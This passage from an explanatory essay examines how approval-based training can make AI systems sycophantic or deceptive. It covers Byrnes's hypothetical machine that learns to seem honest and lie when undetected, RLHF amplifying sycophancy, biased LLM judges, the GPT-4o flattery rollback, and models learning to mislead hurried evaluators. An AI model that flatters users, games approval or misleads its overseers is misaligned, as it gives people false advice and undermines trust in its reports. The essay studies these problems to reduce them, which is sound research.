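Continued updating would be safer if the agent cared about being honest and not just about people calling it honest. Byrnes therefore asks why people take pride in some things and not others. His example is Bob, a proud wine connoisseur. On the "person-first" route, Bob admires people who are impressed by wine knowledge, so he learns about wine and feels proud when he imagines their reaction. On the "desire-first" route, Bob starts out loving wine. He gets excited when other people talk about it, which leads him to admire them, and he feels proud of sharing their interest when he imagines how they see him. Byrnes suspects that a second mechanism also contributes, but he hasn't worked out its details. He regards the two routes as ends of a spectrum.

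The person-first route would let engineers choose whose approval the machine wants, a power that Byrnes remarks parents lack over whom their teenagers admire. But the engineers could not choose which of that person's preferences the machine learned to satisfy. Suppose they choose Hugh. Not all the actions he approves of will be honest, but all of them will have led him to express approval. Byrnes thinks "coming across as honest" is easier to learn than honesty, because how the machine comes across affects Hugh's immediate reaction.

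Suppose Hugh has 100 conversations with the machine. In 90 it is honest and seems honest, in 5 it is honest but seems evasive, and in 5 it lies convincingly. Hugh approves of only the 95 conversations in which it seems honest. A machine that expected approval for seeming honest would predict his reaction all 100 times, while one that expected approval for being honest would be right only 90 times. The machine therefore learns from Hugh's reactions to seem honest, even though he sincerely loves honesty.

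Engineers might try to stop training after the machine has learned honesty but before it has learned to deceive. Byrnes doubts this would work, because he expects the machine to learn the more troublesome kinds of approval-seeking first.

He prefers the desire-first route, starting with a dislike of confusion and a delight in understanding. These alone would not make a machine safe, since any capable agent has reasons to avoid confusion. But he thinks they could lead it to admire people who explain things clearly and truthfully, and then to take pride in doing the same. He calls the result a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd". His pessimist argues that pride in being helpful would not be enough, because most people don't consider it kind or helpful to keep pressing someone who is mistaken.

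The person-first route resembles Sivertsen's theory, while the desire-first route is closer to Smith's claim that we admire certain qualities in other people and so want them ourselves. The desire-first route also fits Smith's mathematicians, who were content to have solved a problem even if nobody noticed. A commenter on the approval-directed agents post wonders whether brilliant people such as John von Neumann chose mathematics because others can easily verify good work there, while philosophy and long-term strategy are harder to judge. Byrnes thinks that approval is part of the explanation, but that such people probably also enjoyed thinking about mathematics all the time. He mentions his son, who at about eight would interrupt a dinner conversation about politics to share a discovery about perfect squares.

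Byrnes would still have the machine motivated partly by real people's approval. It would need people to share its insights with, and he thinks wanting their approval has good effects, such as respect for democratic fairness, but also leads to sycophancy and brainwashing. He hopes to balance these motives but gives no method.

### Evidence beyond introspection

Byrnes's case for pride depends heavily on his observations of himself. He says he is more neurotic than most people, and he concedes that he may like the desire-first route partly because it would give the machine a temperament like his own. Smith thought people often can't tell whether even their own actions came from love of praise or love of praiseworthiness. Byrnes's lack of worry about public disagreement could also come from expecting to win the respect of people who admire frankness.

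Research on punishment offers a rival explanation for why people behave well when nobody is watching. In *Signaling when no one is watching*, Jordan and Rand (2019) ask why people punish wrongdoers in anonymous, one-time encounters, where punishing can't improve anyone's reputation. They argue that people rely on a mental shortcut about reputation. If honesty works the same way, people may behave well unobserved out of a habit suited to being observed. An agent that always knew when it was unobserved would not need that habit.

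Byrnes writes in the comments on *6 reasons* that an ideal planner that wanted allies could act as if it cared about approval whenever this helped, and stop when it didn't. He thinks humans evolved to want approval for its own sake because they plan badly and would otherwise neglect their reputations, much as people who can't feel pain are often careless about injuries. He does not expect this explanation to apply to AGIs. If he is right, greater intelligence would give a machine no reason to acquire Approval Reward, and designers who wanted it would have to add it deliberately. He also says there that he has "strong concerns" that Approval Reward would not work in an AGI, though he has no proof that it can't.

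Experiments on simple artificial agents could test parts of the theory. Engineers might train one group with the reward button and another with something like Approval Reward, then lower the chance of detecting a lie from 10% to zero. If the second group's rate of lying rose from 2% to 30% once detection became impossible, it had probably learned only to avoid getting caught. If the rate stayed at 2%, that would support Byrnes's optimist. The engineers could also give an agent undeserved praise and see whether it corrected them. To check whether its standards stayed accurate, they would have to withhold human labels for a long time and then test it on unfamiliar cases whose right answers they knew. These tests would be harder to run on a very capable agent, which might suspect that the engineers were still watching.

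## How could checking an AI evaluator against human ratings teach it to reward flattery?

Nobody has built the agent that Byrnes describes, but developers already train language models against AI evaluators and check those evaluators against people. The evaluators are cheaper than human raters, but they have biases of their own. According to *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026), a language model acting as a judge may favour an answer for its position in the order, its length, or its origin in the judge's own family of models. In *The RAT* (2026), a study of systems that look up documents before answering, the AI judge passed so many bad answers that its verdicts overstated the systems' success. Even a large number of those verdicts could not replace a modest number from people.

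Checking an evaluator against human ratings can teach it to reward flattery if the raters themselves score flattering answers higher. Suppose a company has an evaluator that scores advice on business plans. People rate a few hundred of the same answers each month, and the company adjusts the evaluator until its scores match theirs. It then trains a chatbot to get high scores. The raters prefer clear, correct advice, but some of them also give extra points to an answer that calls the plan brilliant. Since each rater gives only one number, the evaluator can't tell which points were for being right and which were for being pleasant. It learns to predict the total, and the chatbot learns to raise it. Flattery might appear in one answer in twenty when the raters first see them, and in most answers after training.

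### Measuring an evaluator and retraining it

The company could have used the same ratings without changing the evaluator. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes that developers use a small set of human labels to correct their reported results. Suppose the labels show that an evaluator passes 95% of good answers and 40% of bad ones. If it passes 73 of 100 new answers, about 60 of the 100 are good, because 95% of 60 plus 40% of 40 is 73. The company reports 60% instead of 73%, and the chatbot never trains on the raters' judgments.

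Correcting an evaluator's scores afterwards can change what the chatbot trains on, just as retraining the evaluator does. Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, leaves a cheap, biased judge unchanged and uses examples with known human scores to fit a formula that converts the judge's scores into estimates of human ratings. With 100 examples, a simple linear formula reproduced the spread of human scores better than a more flexible method did, but with 1,500 the flexible method did better on every measure. A company can use the converted scores only for measurement, but training the chatbot on them pushes it towards whatever the raters liked.

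Both kinds of audit need a standard for the right score. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) says that developers mostly treat an AI judge's verdicts as the truth or correct them with rules of thumb. An audit usually treats people's verdicts as the truth, so even an audit that only measures can miss flattery completely. If the raters favour flattering answers, an evaluator that favours them to the same degree will agree with the raters and appear faultless. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* corrects the judge separately within groups where it is biased, such as pairs with one much longer answer. This works for length if the raters ignore length. But on a group of flattering answers, the same method would make the judge favour flattery as often as the raters do.

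An audit meant only to measure chatbots also stops being harmless if the company keeps whichever one does best on it, so developers need a way to keep audits out of training.

### An illustration with two answers

The size of the problem depends on how much the raters like flattery and how far the evaluator would drift without them. A simple model with invented numbers shows how. Suppose that

rating = quality + b × flattery + noise

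where b is the number of points a rater adds for each unit of flattery. The noise is random variation, such as a rater's mood, and averages zero. An honest answer about the business plan has quality 8 and flattery 0. A flattering answer has quality 6, because it leaves out the cash-flow error, and flattery 4. If b is 0.75, raters give the honest answer 8 on average and the flattering one 9. The flattering answer wins whenever 6 + 4b is greater than 8, which means whenever b exceeds 0.5.

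Collecting more ratings makes this worse, because averaging them removes noise that had partly hidden the raters' preference. Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. The flattering answer then gets the higher score about 64% of the time if one person rates each answer, and almost every time if the company averages ratings from 100 people for each answer.

We can compare an audited evaluator with an unaudited one by their squared error, which is the square of the difference between a score and the answer's real quality. If the audited evaluator adopts the average of n ratings, its expected squared error on the flattering answer is (b × flattery)² plus the noise variance divided by n, or 9 + 4/n.

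| Evaluator | Expected squared error on the flattering answer |
|---|---|
| Audited, 1 rating | 13 |
| Audited, 4 ratings | 10 |
| Audited, 100 ratings | 9.04 |
| Unaudited, drifted by 2 points | 4 |
| Unaudited, drifted by 4 points | 16 |

With many ratings, the audit reduces this error only if the evaluator would otherwise have drifted by more than 3 points, the amount added by the raters' preference for flattery. On the honest answer, the audited evaluator's error is 4/n, so the audit reduces the error for almost any amount of drift. A company that tested its evaluator mainly on honest answers would conclude that the audit had worked.

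Training depends on which answer scores higher, though, so squared error isn't quite the right measure. An evaluator that had drifted upwards by 4 points on every answer would give these two 12 and 10, still ranking the honest one higher despite a squared error of 16. The audited evaluator has a smaller error but wrongly scores the flattering one higher. If the drift had instead added 4 points to the flattering answer alone, the scores would be 8 and 10, and the flattering answer would still score higher after an audit lowered its 10 to 9.

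Training can also push a chatbot well beyond the answers the raters saw. Suppose each unit of flattery lowers quality by half a point, as it does between these two answers. An answer with flattery f then has an average rating of 8 + (b − 0.5)f. With b at 0.75, each extra unit raises the rating by a quarter of a point, so an answer with flattery of 10 gets 10.5 although its quality is only 3. With b at 0.45, training would remove flattery. Real raters would probably find that much flattery ridiculous long before it reached 10, and b would fall. But over the range they tolerate, a small difference in their taste can determine whether training increases or reduces flattery.

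Some real evaluators seem to favour flattery and similar features more than people do. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested preference models, which predict the answer people will prefer, for biases towards length, structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. The models favoured these features, and their choices differed widely from people's. Further training on pairs of answers written to differ in these features brought the models closer to human preferences. In cases like this, comparing the evaluator with people helps to remove flattery. The comparison used the majority of three human judgments on each example, so its reliability depends on those judges. It also covered only single exchanges in English, not the long conversations where flattery may build up.

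Taking people out of the process does not make b zero either. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) used preferences from Gemma, Google's language model, which compared answers under the constitution for Claude, a document in which the AI company Anthropic sets out how its Claude models should behave. The researchers then fitted a reward model with a separate weight for each named feature. Sycophancy received a positive weight, although the constitution explicitly discourages it. Because the researchers could see that weight, they could penalise it. After training with the penalty, models changed their ratings of a text less when the user said they liked or disliked it, though some of the effect remained.

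### When training increases agreement

The two-answer model assumes that the chatbot will move towards whichever answer scores higher. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out more exactly when this happens. They consider only requests in which the user reveals a false belief, and count an answer as sycophantic if it endorses that belief. They also assume ideal training, in which the reward model learns from unlimited comparisons and can represent any pattern in them. The language model then reaches the best possible balance between earning reward and staying close to its starting point.

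In this ideal case, training multiplies the starting probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its reward:

new probability of y ∝ starting probability of y × e^(β × r(x, y))

Again, r(x, y) is the reward model's score, and β sets how strongly training favors high-scoring answers. Suppose the chatbot starts by flattering 20% of the time, and the evaluator scores flattering answers 9 and honest ones 8, as above. Training raises the flattery rate to about 40% if β is 1 and about 83% if β is 3. If the chatbot had started by flattering only 1% of the time, the rate would rise to about 3% or 17%, respectively. As Shapira and colleagues point out, training hardly changes a model that already gives the same answer almost every time.

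Real answers of each kind receive many different scores, so we need a more general condition. Let A be 1 if an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. The change in the rate of agreement is

Cov(A, e^(βr)) / E[e^(βr)]

where both the covariance and the average are over answers from the starting model. Agreement therefore increases exactly when e^(βr) is higher on average among agreeing answers than among correcting ones. If the training is gentle, this reduces to asking which group has the higher average reward.

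Under stronger training, a few very high scores can matter more than the average. Suppose every correcting answer scores 1, while 95% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 5% score 5. Agreeing answers average only 0.25. If the chatbot initially agrees 20% of the time, training with β at 0.5 lowers that to 19%, but training with β at 1 raises it to 43%, because the rare agreeing answers that score 5 become much more common. A developer who tried a short, cautious training run first could see sycophancy fall and wrongly expect it to keep falling.

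The rewards are learned from raters' comparisons, but comparing two agreeing answers, or two correcting ones, doesn't show which kind raters prefer. Shapira and colleagues therefore look at mixed pairs, with one answer of each kind. For each pair they take the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer, which is positive if raters usually choose it and negative if they usually don't. If the raters' choices fit the formula that the reward model uses, the average of these log-odds equals the average reward gap between agreeing and correcting answers. If the fit is poor, a large enough bias still produces a gap in the same direction. Raters can choose the agreeing answer in most pairs without creating a gap in its favor, because a few strong preferences for correcting answers can outweigh many slight preferences for agreeing ones.

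Balancing the raters or topics would not necessarily remove the bias. One user may write that a tax cut will pay for itself, and another that no tax cut ever could. If raters favour the answer that supports the user in both cases, the reward model learns to reward agreement, even though the raters have shown no political preference.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might do this. Raters may like an answer that seems kind to the user even when they know the user is wrong, or they may share the user's mistake. From the second reason, Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training will produce more sycophancy when the people who write the requests also rate the answers, but they did not test this. If they are right, a company that wants ratings of advice on a business plan would do better to ask strangers than the person who wrote the plan. Smith would have expected this,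 since that person wants to hear that the plan is good. But strangers would only help if they knew enough to find an error in, for example, the plan's cash-flow table.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement. They collected questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with public reward models trained on human comparisons. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more candidates produced more sycophancy on questions where the reward favoured agreement and less on the others.

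So these reward models scored corrections higher on most of the questions, and using them to train a chatbot would often have made it more truthful. The exact proportion is uncertain because the researchers gave the model different instructions to produce the two kinds of answer, so some of the gap may reflect an encouraging tone rather than agreement. Some deployed systems use much larger reward models, which may behave differently.

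The result does not require biased raters, either. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied OLMo 3, a language model with published training data. Its developers had produced many preference pairs without asking anyone to compare the answers, by labelling a large model's answer as better and a small model's as worse. The large model happened to be 22.5 times as likely to abandon a correct answer when a user objected. After training on the full set of pairs, OLMo 3 gave in 32% of the time, up from 12%. When the researchers trained on the large-and-small-model pairs with the labels reversed, the rate fell to 0.6%. They found no example in the data of a model wrongly giving in to a user, so an auditor checking the pairs for flattery would have found nothing to remove.

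### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose to correct the reward by subtracting a penalty λ from any answer that endorses a false belief. They show that the smallest sufficient penalty is

λ = (1/β) × log(m₁ / m₀)

where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(βr) among agreeing and correcting answers. If m₁ is no larger than m₀, no penalty is necessary. In the business-plan example λ is exactly 1, which lowers the flattering answer's score from 9 to 8. The chatbot then goes on flattering 20% of the time, as it did before training. Among all the models that are no more sycophantic than the starting one, this penalty gives the one closest to what ordinary training would have produced, so it should preserve as much as possible of what the raters taught it.

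Calculating a separate penalty for every request would be impractical, so they also derive one penalty for all requests. This keeps sycophancy from rising on average, though it may still rise on some requests. The proposal is a mathematical result, and they have not trained a model with it. They cite an earlier experiment in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy.

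The penalty only brings sycophancy back to its starting level, which may already be high. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) found that most of the sycophancy in three open model families was present before preference training began. However, *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) attributes some of the disagreement about this to how researchers measure sycophancy.

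The penalty also requires a program that can detect when an answer endorses a false belief. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, argue that neither agreement nor warmth is sycophantic in itself. Their definition has three conditions: the user expresses a belief, preference or view of themselves; the model moves towards it; and the answer becomes less sound as a result, for instance by dropping a necessary correction. A chatbot that praises a good business plan meets only the first two conditions. One that helps to write the next chapter without mentioning the plan's quality may meet all three. A simple detector of agreement could penalise the first answer and miss the second.

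Developers could use another language model to look for these subtler cases, but they would have to check that model against people's judgments too. If the people who label its examples miss the error in the cash-flow table, they will mark praise for the plan as deserved. The detector will learn not to flag that praise, and the chatbot will learn which kinds of flattery aren't penalized.

### Whether raters know what they chose

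So far we have assumed that a rater's preference, even if biased, is fixed and that the audit records it. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tests this assumption with a method that psychologists had earlier used with photographs of faces. In those experiments, people picked the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter secretly handed them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Most people didn't notice the swap, and many explained a choice they had never made. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

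Fifty online workers each read 20 pairs of chatbot answers and picked the better one in each pair. On some trials, they were asked on the next page to justify the answer they had picked. Four times per person, the page showed the answer they had rejected instead. They noticed only 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 noticed none.

One person had to choose between two explanations of why people call Lucifer the morning star. They picked the one that described Venus shining in the morning sky. The page then showed them the other, which said Lucifer is a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. They praised it as "specific and accurate".

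An ordinary audit records people's first choice, whereas the experiment changed what they saw after they had chosen, so the result doesn't mean that 91% of human ratings are worthless. In about a third of the swapped trials, the written reasons fitted the answer the person had originally picked, so they had retained something about that choice. In another fifth, the reasons fitted the substituted answer, and in about a third they were too vague to fit either. Wu used language models to classify the explanations and checked the classifications by hand. Some people may also have noticed a swap and said nothing, since nine who had objected to none of the swaps described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards.

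The result is a bigger problem for audits that ask raters to confirm or explain their verdicts. People's explanations for swapped answers were about as long as their genuine ones and took about as long to write. If a rater says she preferred the flattering answer because it was better organised, the company can't conclude that flattery had no effect on her. Smith similarly said that a man may not know how far he acted from love of praise.

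AI judges did better on one version of the test and much worse on another. Wu had fifteen language models choose between answers, then calmly told each one that it had preferred the other answer. Nine almost never accepted this, while the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. Some of the successes depended on the model's earlier explanation still being in the conversation. When the first reply contained only a choice, one model's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, although six models still caught nearly every false statement. But when the experimenter correctly stated a model's choice, said the other answer was much better and asked it to reconsider, a typical model gave in about 91% of the time. A company that replaced its human raters with these models would need to keep its requests from revealing which answer somebody wanted to win.

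Wu also tested how unreliable labels affect a reward model by swapping the preferred and rejected answers in some of its training pairs. With 20% of the labels swapped, the smaller of two reward models predicted human choices only 2.5 percentage points less accurately, but the average difference between its scores for preferred and rejected answers fell by more than half. Swapping the closest pairs did far more damage than swapping the clearest ones. With half of all labels swapped, which makes them random, the answer the corrupted model scored highest out of 64 was no better than one picked at random, according to a reward model trained on the original labels. The corrupted model's own scores still rose with the number of candidates, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the answers were steadily improving.

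These swaps were mostly random, so they correspond to noise in the two-answer model, not b. Random mistakes weaken the evaluator's preference for good answers but do not make it favor flattering ones. Wu argues that real preferences depend systematically on how the question is asked, which would produce bias as well as noise. That is plausible, but a rater's failure to notice a swap does not show which kind of answer the rater favors.

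The company could learn more by showing the same people the same pairs a few weeks later. If they reversed half of their verdicts, the ratings would be mostly noise, and the company could collect more or ask clearer questions. If they picked the flattering answer both times, the company would know their preference was stable but would still have to find out whether they had seen the error in the cash-flow table.

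## What have experiments and deployed systems shown?

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, a language model that ran its chatbot ChatGPT. Four days later the company began withdrawing the new version because it flattered users. The model also endorsed users' doubts, fed their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of two accounts that OpenAI published. In both, OpenAI attributed the problem partly to how it had used feedback from users in training.

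### The GPT-4o update

The second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the company combines several reward signals when it trains a model. These signals measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI had good reason to add it, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

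An invented example of a two-part reward shows how this could happen. The primary signal gives honest advice on a business plan 8 points and flattering advice 6, while thumbs ratings give them 6 and 9. If the thumbs ratings make up 30% of the reward, honest advice scores higher, 7.4 to 6.9. If they make up half, flattering advice scores higher, 7.5 to 7.

The update also included changes meant to make better use of fresher data and of memory, which is what ChatGPT retains about a user from earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In the example, honest advice leads by 2 points without the thumbs, and adding them at 30% cuts the lead to 0.5. A memory change that cut the lead by 0.6 would also look harmless by itself, but the two together would put flattery ahead.

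Before releasing the new version, OpenAI ran offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. Users in a small trial also seemed to like the model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who judge a model by talking to it at length, thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style and did not explicitly mention sycophancy. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, yet none of its pre-release tests measured it. The company had to weigh the good results against a few testers' unease, and it released the model because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

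The user trial was badly suited to finding this fault. OpenAI judged such trials partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and their preferences between answers, so the trial measured much the same thing as the new reward signal, which was users' approval. If that approval had taught the model to flatter, other users would probably approve of the result. The expert testers knew OpenAI's rules for the model well, so they could check its answers against those rules instead of relying only on whether they enjoyed them.

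The case broadly fits the worry about approval, since real people's approval became a reward and the model came to flatter them. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and neither account compares the update with a version trained without the thumbs ratings. OpenAI also doesn't say what went into its primary signal. If that signal was also based on human ratings, one kind of human judgment had been limiting flattery until another kind outweighed it.

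OpenAI describes the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward, not as a way to correct an existing evaluator, so they were not a human audit either. Users did help expose the fault. After the release, OpenAI monitored user feedback and internal signals for two days, concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and thanked everyone who had spoken up. A company can use complaints about flattery as evidence even if it has misused thumbs-ups as a reward.

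### How often raters prefer flattery

Researchers had suspected well before this that human ratings contribute to sycophancy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in five AI assistants and looked for its cause in the comparisons between answers that developers use for training. Raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. Both people and preference models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. Many later papers repeated this explanation, though Yang and colleagues complain that few tested it further.

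One difficulty is that agreeing with the user is often right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tried to separate deserved from undeserved agreement in three collections of human ratings. In Chatbot Arena, visitors to a public website ask questions and vote between two answers. For Anthropic's HH-RLHF, paid workers picked the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. For Community Alignment, people in five countries chose among four answers. The researchers had a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid and rate each answer from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation).

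| Ratings | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Raters in all three collections mildly preferred the more agreeable answer, and much of that preference was for agreement with users who were right. When a user made a valid factual claim, raters favoured the more agreeable answer by about 14 points in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and by 4 in Community Alignment. The collections differed much more over claims about morals or relationships that the grader judged invalid. On these, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points and HH-RLHF's workers by 3.4, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. When more was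 at stake, the preference for the more agreeable answer roughly doubled in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 points to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions, so the result roughly fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture about self-interested raters. But the collections also differ in their topics, the answers being compared and the instructions given to raters, and any of these could explain the contrast. The figures also depend on which claims an AI grader judged valid. Two other graders found the same direction of preference in each collection, but all three could make the same mistake about, for example, who was in the wrong in a family quarrel.

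Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise another possibility, that ratings could teach flattery even if raters made no mistakes. Suppose that 80 of 100 users are right about something and 20 are wrong, and that raters always prefer a chatbot to agree with the users who are right and correct the others. An evaluator that can't tell who is right learns only that raters prefer agreement 80 times in 100, so it scores agreement higher for everyone, including the 20 who are wrong.

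In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) asked people to rate an assistant they had just used, whereas preference datasets record choices between written answers. They made four versions of the assistant from the same language model by varying its instructions. They told the objective version to judge claims on their merits, remain respectful, and keep its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason. They told the mildly sycophantic version to acknowledge the user's view first and criticise very gently, and the strongly sycophantic version to put agreement before accuracy. The baseline received no special instructions.

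All four versions got about 53 or 54% of general knowledge questions right when no user pressured them. In another test, a user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. By the end, the objective version was still right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the baseline, 44.7% for the mildly sycophantic version and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic one.

Two hundred people then used one of the versions to discuss three policies: stronger moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. They liked the objective version least. On a five-point scale, it averaged 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version. It scored 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the baseline. People who talked to the objective version lost confidence in their opinion in 13.9% of discussions, compared with 3.6% for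 the baseline, but that difference became statistically uncertain once the researchers allowed for the number of outcomes they had tested.

These people were not choosing wrong answers over right ones, because the three policies have no agreed right answer and the researchers measured accuracy in separate tests. The objective version may also have sounded colder, and Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of its tone from that of its disagreement. Still, participants rated that version lowest, so a company that trained on satisfaction scores like these would push its model away from the version that best resisted pressure to say something false. That version is also the closest to the companion Smith recommended, the one likely to indulge us least.

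The participants did not rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the baseline. Perhaps ordinary chatbots already flatter about as much as people want. But the study had only about 50 participants for each version, so it could have missed a modest preference for sycophancy. A company with millions of ratings could detect a much smaller preference and train on it.

In a second study, 198 people wrote emails, such as a complaint about receiving the wrong headphones, and revised them after feedback from one of the four versions. An AI graded the finished emails, and their quality did not differ significantly between versions. The tasks may have been too easy to reveal a difference. A user who needs help with a cash-flow table depends more on the assistant's honesty than a user writing a complaint about headphones.

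There is good evidence that raters sometimes prefer flattery. The preference is usually slight, and it varies too much with the raters, the subject and the instructions for a single figure to describe it.

### What training on ratings adds

Training can amplify even a slight preference into a large effect. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, odds of about 1.43 to 1. Suppose a reward model learned exactly that preference, and a chatbot agreed with its users 20% of the time before training. In Shapira and colleagues' ideal case, training with β at 3 would multiply the chatbot's odds of agreeing by 1.43³, or about 2.9, raising its rate of agreement to about 42%. With the odds from Community Alignment, the rate would be only about 25%. The calculation treats every pair as a choice between agreeing and correcting, though many were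 not, so it shows only how much a small difference between groups of raters can matter.

The evidence from real training is mixed. Sharma and colleagues found that some kinds of sycophancy increased during reinforcement learning of Anthropic's model Claude 2, but that the model was already sycophantic when this training began, so earlier stages must have contributed.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied a related problem in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model had correctly answered a question about a text or written a program. Training on human feedback made people more likely to believe the model had succeeded but did not make it better at the tasks, so in Smith's terms it earned more praise without becoming more praiseworthy. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by about 24% on the questions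 and 18% on the programs.

The model had become more convincing, which isn't quite sycophancy, since it was not adopting a belief that the user had expressed. The people judging it were in a hurry, and they might have caught more errors with an hour for each answer. But developers also collect ratings from people in a hurry, and a rater who can't find an error will reward whatever makes an answer look correct.

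Yang and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that preference training often adds little. They studied three small language models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. The base model has learned only to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it to imitate sample answers to many kinds of request, and preference training trains it to favour the better of two answers. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 have a last stage of reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

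The researchers gave every copy three tests. The first measured how often the model abandoned a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question when a user disputed it with increasingly elaborate arguments. In the second, users described themselves and gave an opinion, and the model had to pick one of two sides. A model that ignored the user's opinion would agree with it about 50% of the time. The third measured how often the model gave advice that validated the user's feelings, avoided direct guidance or accepted a questionable assumption.

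| Test | Model | Base | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons correct answer | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Shares user's opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
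| Indulges user in advice | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. It lowered the score in four others and made no difference in one. Averaged over all nine, it added about a quarter of a point. The largest increase after fine-tuning came in OLMo 3's last stage, when the rewards were supposed to come from checkable answers rather than preferences. During that stage, the model became 11.7 points more likely to share the user's opinion.

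Blank and colleagues had found that OLMo 3 gave in to a user's objection 20 percentage points more often after preference training, while Yang and colleagues found a rise of only 3.3 points on their nearest test. The simulated user in Yang and colleagues' test argues harder, sometimes citing sources, and OLMo 3 already yielded 60.5% of the time before preference training. A gentler test may leave more room for training to raise the rate. The size of the effect therefore depends on the kind of pressure a researcher expects users to apply.

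There is evidence that training on ratings can increase sycophancy, but not that it usually does. In Yang and colleagues' comparisons, preference training reduced sycophancy about as often as it increased it. Most of the public reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested scored corrections higher on most questions.

### Sycophancy from other sources

Yang and colleagues found that models were already sycophantic before preference training, which suggests that human ratings are not the main source of sycophancy. In all nine comparisons, supervised fine-tuning alone brought the model to at least 92% of the sycophancy score it had after preference training. On the test of indulgent advice, fine-tuning raised scores by 27 to 36 points, while preference training changed them by 4 points at most.

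The 92% figure slightly overstates how much of the sycophancy was present before preference training, because it includes agreement that a neutral model would also show. It comes from Tülu 3 on the test of opinions, where a neutral model would score about 50%. Tülu 3 scored 34.8 points above that level after fine-tuning and 42 points above it after preference training, so 83% of the excess agreement was already present after fine-tuning. On the test of correct answers, all three base models yielded even more often than the fine-tuned ones, although base models are hard to test because they have not learned to hold a conversation.

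The researchers also looked for the source of the sycophancy in the training data. They took pairs of answers, one agreeing with the user and one not, and computed the average difference in the model's internal activity between the two. Adding this difference to the model's activity while it wrote made SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 much more sycophantic but had less effect on OLMo 3. They then measured how strongly each set of training examples produced the same pattern. Fine-tuning and preference-training examples scored about the same on average, but the models had seen 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples. The four highest-scoring datasets for each model all came from fine-tuning.

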